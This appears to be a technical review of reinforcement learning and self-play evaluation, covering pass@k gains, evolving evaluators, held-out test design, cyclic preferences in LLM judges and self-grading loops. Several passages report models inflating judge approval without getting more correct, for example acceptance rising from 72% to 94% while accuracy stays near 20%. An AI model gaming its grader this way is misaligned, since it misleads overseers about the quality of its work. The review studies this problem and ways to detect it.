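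*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. These problems were already well within the untrained model's ability. It solved all 29 when given 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. The paper still concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

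The clearest evidence of an extension comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal conditions that a program's results must meet. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the roughly 300 test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. It solved 33 problems only after training and one only before. The trained model solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256.

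Training on tasks with many steps has also produced gains at higher k. *KARL* (2026) describes training an agent, a model that takes actions such as running searches. The trained agent's best result in two attempts exceeded the untrained model's best in sixteen, though the untrained model might still have caught up if given hundreds of attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, across several training algorithms and model families.

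The results may disagree partly because the starting models differ in how often they succeed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows mathematically that when only the final answer earns a reward, an answer the model almost never gives can become exponentially harder to learn as it gets longer, though checking each step reduces the problem.

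An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. A small Qwen model initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Rewards for complete success failed to teach it the behaviour, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. This is a large practical gain, although even at the initial rate, the model would have had about a 72% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts.

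Whether reinforcement learning lowers pass@k at large k also depends on the training objective. The objective introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* raised pass@k above the untrained model's level in most settings, even for very large k.

Self-play could help where the starting model rarely succeeds. If a solver has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, it will almost never earn a reward. A good proposer could write easier, related problems that raise this chance to one in 20, which is high enough for ordinary training to work. Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving run is consistent with this, since it proved more targets than repeated sampling from the untrained model. A proposer that has drifted would not write these intermediate problems, however much reward it earned.

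### A fixed test as a ceiling

Even a clean test eventually stops distinguishing between strong models. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) that a fixed evaluator therefore limits any system that improves itself by trying to score higher. Their method lets the evaluators evolve along with the system. It edits the code around the language model, including its prompts, tools and working procedure, but not the model's weights.

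In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and a reviewer decided whether to accept them. When the reviewer was kept fixed, it accepted all 75 papers in the validation set by the end of the search. Its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones, so they could not guide further search.

Changing the reviewer creates the opposite problem, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable. The method handles this as follows.

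1. The search runs in phases. Within a phase, the evaluator stays frozen, so all the agents face the same standard.
2. At the end of a phase, new evaluators compete with the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. A new evaluator takes over only if it has a higher cautious score, the 5th percentile of the range of accuracies compatible with its results. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets 0.53, while one that is right on 40 of 50 gets 0.69.
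4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and scores agents again when the search returns to them.

Iacob and colleagues say the fixed examples stop the evaluators from drifting, but acknowledge that they also limit what the evaluators can learn to recognise. The method therefore still depends on a fixed standard, although it applies this standard to the evaluators as well as the agents.

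The main result comes from DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks. An agent from the new method solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The difference is only two tasks, and it comes from one search with each method. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, an agent from the new method solved 119 of 166 tasks, and one from the fixed-evaluator search solved 116.

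The DeepSWE result is also weak evidence on whether a better evaluator helps. The search produced the winning agent after three changes of code reviewer, but every reviewer before the final one accepted nearly all the code it reviewed, including code that failed the tests, so these reviewers could hardly guide the search. The winning agent may have benefited from code that the programmer and reviewer shared, or its two-task lead may be due to chance.

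### Why the evolving evaluator still needed a held-out test

The researchers could not have shown a gain using only the scores inside each search. In the paper-writing experiment, the run with the fixed reviewer stalled, yet it had the highest acceptance rate, 100%, compared with 90.1% for the full method. Its reviewer judged only 78% of the labelled papers correctly, compared with 95% for the full method's reviewer.

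The labelled examples could not serve as the final test either, because the system used them to choose evaluators. Iacob and colleagues therefore divided the data into three parts: one to guide changes to the code, one to select agents and evaluators, and one to measure the selected agents. For DeepSWE, they also kept all tasks from the same software project in one part, so that an agent could not benefit from a project it had already worked on.

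In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Iacob writes that a fixed test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". This is true only of a test that guides a search. A fixed test can stop being useful for choosing the next agent and still show whether the last agent is better than the first. Once the best agents solve nearly everything on it, researchers need a harder test, and they should also run the old agents on the new test.

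### Designing a held-out test

Several seeds are necessary because two runs of the same method can end at different levels, as in the GuanDan experiments. If the standard deviation between runs is two points, then with three runs per method, the difference between two methods' average scores has a standard error of 1.6 points.

Researchers should fix the stopping point before training. In Wang and colleagues' fifteen-round R-Zero run, choosing the best round instead of the last would have added 4.4 points. If a method includes early stopping, the stopping rule should use a validation set, and every method compared should have the same opportunity to stop early. Reporting the final round's score as well would show whether the model later lost its gains.

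Test questions should be newer than the starting model's training data, or come from a program that can generate new ones. The 2025 AIME was new for Qwen2.5 but may not be for a model trained in 2026. A new competition often has only about 30 questions, so researchers may need to combine several. In self-play, a proposer that has memorised a test could also write the test's questions into the training data. Searching the generated problems for close copies would catch the most obvious cases.

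Researchers should report results on tasks close to the training problems separately from results on more distant ones. For Absolute Zero, predicting the output of new programs would be a close test, and mathematics competitions would be a distant one. If only the close score rises, the model has probably learned a specialised skill. If only the distant score rises, better formatting or recall of leaked questions becomes a more likely explanation. A combined score can hide these differences, as it hid the collapse in Pu and colleagues' leaky-gate experiment.

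Tests on distant tasks also need several runs. In one of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The held-out task was to write rewards that taught it to jump. All five searches with gradually harder walking tasks succeeded, compared with three of five with the ordinary task. This is encouraging, but if the two methods were equally good and two of the ten searches failed, both failures would fall in the ordinary-task group 22% of the time.

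The baseline should use as much computation as the self-play run, including the computation the proposer uses to write problems that the gate rejects. Otherwise, the gain may come from longer training. On DeepSWE, the new method used 587 million tokens before it produced its best agent, and the older method used 429 million. These counts give output tokens more weight because they cost more. The older search continued to about 2.5 billion tokens without finding a better agent, so extra computation alone did not let it catch up with the new method in that run.

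What a self-play gain shows depends on the baseline. Comparing it with the gain from training on human-written problems tests whether self-play is a good substitute for them. Comparing it with training with a frozen proposer tests whether the problems need to adapt to the solver, and comparing it with training with random rewards tests whether the feedback matters.

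## Loops refereed by a language model judge

Held-out tests need correct answers, which many tasks, such as writing summaries or giving advice, don't have. For these tasks, researchers use loops in which a language model judges the outputs. The judge can prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each comparison is reasonable on its own.

### How preferences become cyclic

Two criteria are enough. Suppose a judge prefers the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is at least two points more accurate.

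| Answer | Accuracy out of 10 | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 300 |
| B | 7 | 200 |
| C | 6 | 100 |

B beats A and C beats B, because in each case the winner is shorter and only one point less accurate. But A beats C, because A is two points more accurate. If a model starts with answers like A and each round trains it to beat its previous answers, it wins three rounds by moving to B, then to C, and then back to A. Its accuracy falls by two points over the first two rounds and recovers in the third.

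A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on most of three criteria can also produce a cycle. Suppose it ranks three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for brevity and C, A, B for clarity. Then A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and clarity. The same cycle appears if the rankings come from three people and the majority decides. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces the study of such majority cycles back to Condorcet in 1785 and notes that they are common when the options are nearly equal, as answers from successive rounds of self-play often are.

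Random errors can also produce circles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) suggests looking for rock-paper-scissors patterns that recur across samples, since a circle due to chance should mostly disappear when the judge repeats its comparisons.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 20 language models' answers to about 800 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs. It saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave that a particular answer was better. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

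The table gives the percentage of instructions with nontransitive results. The columns with ties include cases such as A beating B and B beating C while A ties with C. The columns without ties include almost only full cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
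| Three of clearly different strength | 4.0 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| One leader, two similar | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Two similar, one weaker | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Three similar | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Full circles were rare, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often when all three models were similar.

Many nontransitive verdicts coincided with position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three similar models, it gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one of these was nontransitive. The other 67 nontransitive cases came from instructions on which at least one verdict changed with the order. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of nontransitivity but not the only one. Its effect may be smaller than these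 figures suggest, because closely matched answers make both nontransitive verdicts and verdicts that change with the order more likely.

Showing each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's nontransitive cases by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing one order at random. Asking it to reason before deciding made its verdicts depend less on order but raised nontransitive cases among the three similar models from 68 to 153.

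GPT-3.5-Turbo was a much weaker judge. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed with the order of the answers. It still produced few full circles, possibly because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided its averaged verdicts. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly transitive, so a low rate of circles is not evidence of good judgment.

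Results for newer judges vary with the task and the measure. When models compared long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5. For summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted only groups of three in which every verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, and found circles in at most 1.7% of them.

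Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a nontransitivity rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but they counted every answer that belonged to a nontransitive group of any size and treated order-dependent verdicts as ties. Removing contradictory preferences from a smaller judge's training data lowered its rate from 64.3% to 50.5% but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 points.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

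AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed, on average, on the rank of 61% of the models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since models of similar strength can easily swap places.

The results averaged over all instructions contained no cycles, but the win rates did not always fit a single strength score per model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If each model had a single score, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

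Xu and colleagues then ran a round-robin tournament among the models and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. They compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation with people's votes | With a correction for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 96.4% |

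The round-robin helped, but correcting the judge's preference for long answers helped much more. Part of the round-robin's advantage may come from using ten times as many comparisons. A tournament that matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar rating performed almost as well with fewer comparisons. It takes about five pairings to add a model to a list of 20.

Several baselines are better than one, as with anchor opponents in games, but adding more does not remove a consistent bias in the judge.

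### Aiming for a model that no alternative beats

The usual way to train chatbots on preferences gives each answer a single score, which cannot represent a circle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed learning a preference model instead. It takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each possible answer, that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

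π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an answer from π beats one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which on average wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Everyone is otherwise indifferent. Each answer then beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often, so the equilibrium strategy is to give each answer a third of the time.

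If the first group shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35%, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 35% for answer 1, 35% for answer 2 and 30% for answer 3. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry score would always give answer 1. If the first group instead grew to just over a third, that policy would always give answer 2.

Munos and colleagues train the model against a mixture of its current and initial versions to find the equilibrium. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a slightly modified game. Fictitious play guarantees convergence only for the average over past rounds.

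Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a simpler method with the same aim.

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A preference model estimates how often each answer would beat the current model's other answers.
3. Training multiplies each answer's probability by approximately exp(η × win rate), where η sets the size of the step, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time gains 35% relative to one that wins half the time.
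4. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

With a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval by more than 11 points, to 38.8%.

Both methods address circles, but the equilibrium depends on the preference model. If it rewards flattery, the policy that no alternative beats will flatter.

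### Splitting preferences into transitive and cyclic parts

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a preference model that uses game theory's split between transitive and cyclic parts. The model gives each answer a quality score and a vector. The log-odds of one answer beating another are the difference in their quality scores plus a cyclic term, which in the simplest case is the sine of the angle between their vectors.

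Three answers of equal quality, with arrows 120 degrees apart, form a circle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. A fourth answer with quality 2 points higher beats each of the three at least 73% of the time, whichever way its arrow points. A purely cyclic model with one arrow per answer cannot represent the fourth answer's wins over all three, because an answer in that model can beat only those whose arrows lie within the half-circle ahead of its own, and three arrows 120 degrees apart do not fit within a half-circle.

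The combined model was slightly better at identifying good answers. On RewardBench 2, a test for preference models, it scored 57.6% with a small base model and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 56.4% and 70.1% for the best alternatives. However, the cyclic part probably carried some information about overall quality, because the arrows should average out to zero but pointed mostly one way in the version that Huang and colleagues checked.

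They then used the model for three rounds of self-play with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In round t, the transitive part had weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part had zero weight in round 1, about 0.3 in round 2 and about 0.4 in round 3. The table compares this method with Wu and colleagues' method, run with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give win rates in percent against fixed opponents, while MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10. Each cell lists rounds 1, 2 and 3.

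| Preference model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Small, Bradley–Terry | 37.4, 38.8, 40.1 | 32.9, 37.8, 40.9 | 8.00, 7.98, 8.08 |
| Small, split | 40.3, 40.5, 44.8 | 36.7, 41.2, 46.8 | 8.11, 8.29, 8.24 |
| Larger, Bradley–Terry | 38.9, 38.2, 40.6 | 35.2, 40.9, 43.7 | 8.25, 8.16, 7.99 |
| Larger, split | 39.8, 40.7, 41.9 | 34.4, 45.5, 44.7 | 8.11, 8.14, 7.86 |

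The split model finished ahead on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but with the larger preference model its MT-Bench score fell below the starting level. The results do not show that ordinary training had cycled. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences, and the runs that used one also improved a great deal against fixed opponents. Matches between the models from rounds 1, 2 and 3 would test for cycling directly.

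Huang and colleagues also prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium, but they don't prove this for the final policy.

GPT models judged all three benchmarks. On 500 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human annotator 88% of the time, so the large gains are better supported than the small differences between methods.

### When a model grades itself

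A judge can have cyclic preferences without changing. Judge drift means the judge itself changes, for example because the same model writes and grades the answers. Scores can also rise because the answers become more convincing without becoming better. Three measurements help separate these cases.

| What is happening | Original judge compares answers from all rounds | Each round's judge grades the same old answers | Independent check of correctness |
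|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine progress | New answers beat all earlier ones | Grades stay level | Improves |
| Cyclic preference | New answers beat the last round's but lose to some older ones | Grades stay level | No lasting gain |
| Judge drift toward leniency | No steady gain | Grades rise | No gain |
| More convincing errors | New answers beat all earlier ones | Grades stay level | No gain |

Only an independent check can distinguish progress from errors that convince the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such a check on Qwen3-4B. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged whether they were right, without seeing the correct answers. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about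 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's scores did not inflate.

The original judge, kept frozen, accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after the first round, so the answers had changed as well as the judge.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 84% before self-play, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points afterward. This gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so inflation is most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong. Inflation also varies by run, appearing in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B.

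In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) describe a judge that changed during training. They trained a small Gemma 4 model on moral dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and judged all 28 pairs in both orders. After training, its verdicts on human-written arguments changed with the order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. When its verdict was the same in both orders, it agreed with people about as often as before.

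The model's own moral decisions became more consistent. In ambiguous scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its decisions, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

A rising score in one role can also hide a decline in another. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge that also checks its own judgments. Its accuracy on human-labelled rules rose until training ended at step 200, but its exact-match rate as a checker peaked at 48.2% around step 130 and then fell to 36.0%.

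### Frozen judges, panels and human spot checks

A frozen judge applies the same standard to every round, so comparing its scores with a changing judge's can reveal that the changing judge has become more lenient, but not errors that both judges miss. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), trained models kept high scores from judges while producing many invalid programs, which running the code would have exposed.

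Using several judges can reveal a quirk that affects only one of them, but not a weakness they share. Zhou had other models grade answers from before and after self-play. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. When an answer needed approval from both of these judges and Qwen3-4B, the share still rose from 44% to 55%. After training directly against this panel, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, and a larger judge outside it also accepted more of them. A majority vote can also produce cyclic preferences even when no judge on the panel has them.

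Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's was more effective. A Qwen3-4B judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was just told to recompute the solution. This worked because the judge could reason and solved 93% of the questions itself. On programming tasks, the same change made a weak judge slightly worse. The method also requires answers that the judge can match exactly, so it does not transfer easily to essays or advice.

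Human spot checks can detect errors that all the model judges share if the errors are common enough. Fifty checks would easily expose a judge that accepts 94% of answers when only 20% are right. But if a new kind of error affects 1% of answers, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of missing it. People can also find a wrong answer convincing, so where possible they should work out their own answer before reading the model's.

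Known answers can stabilise training as well as measure it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward from its judge kept rising. Giving the judge the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.
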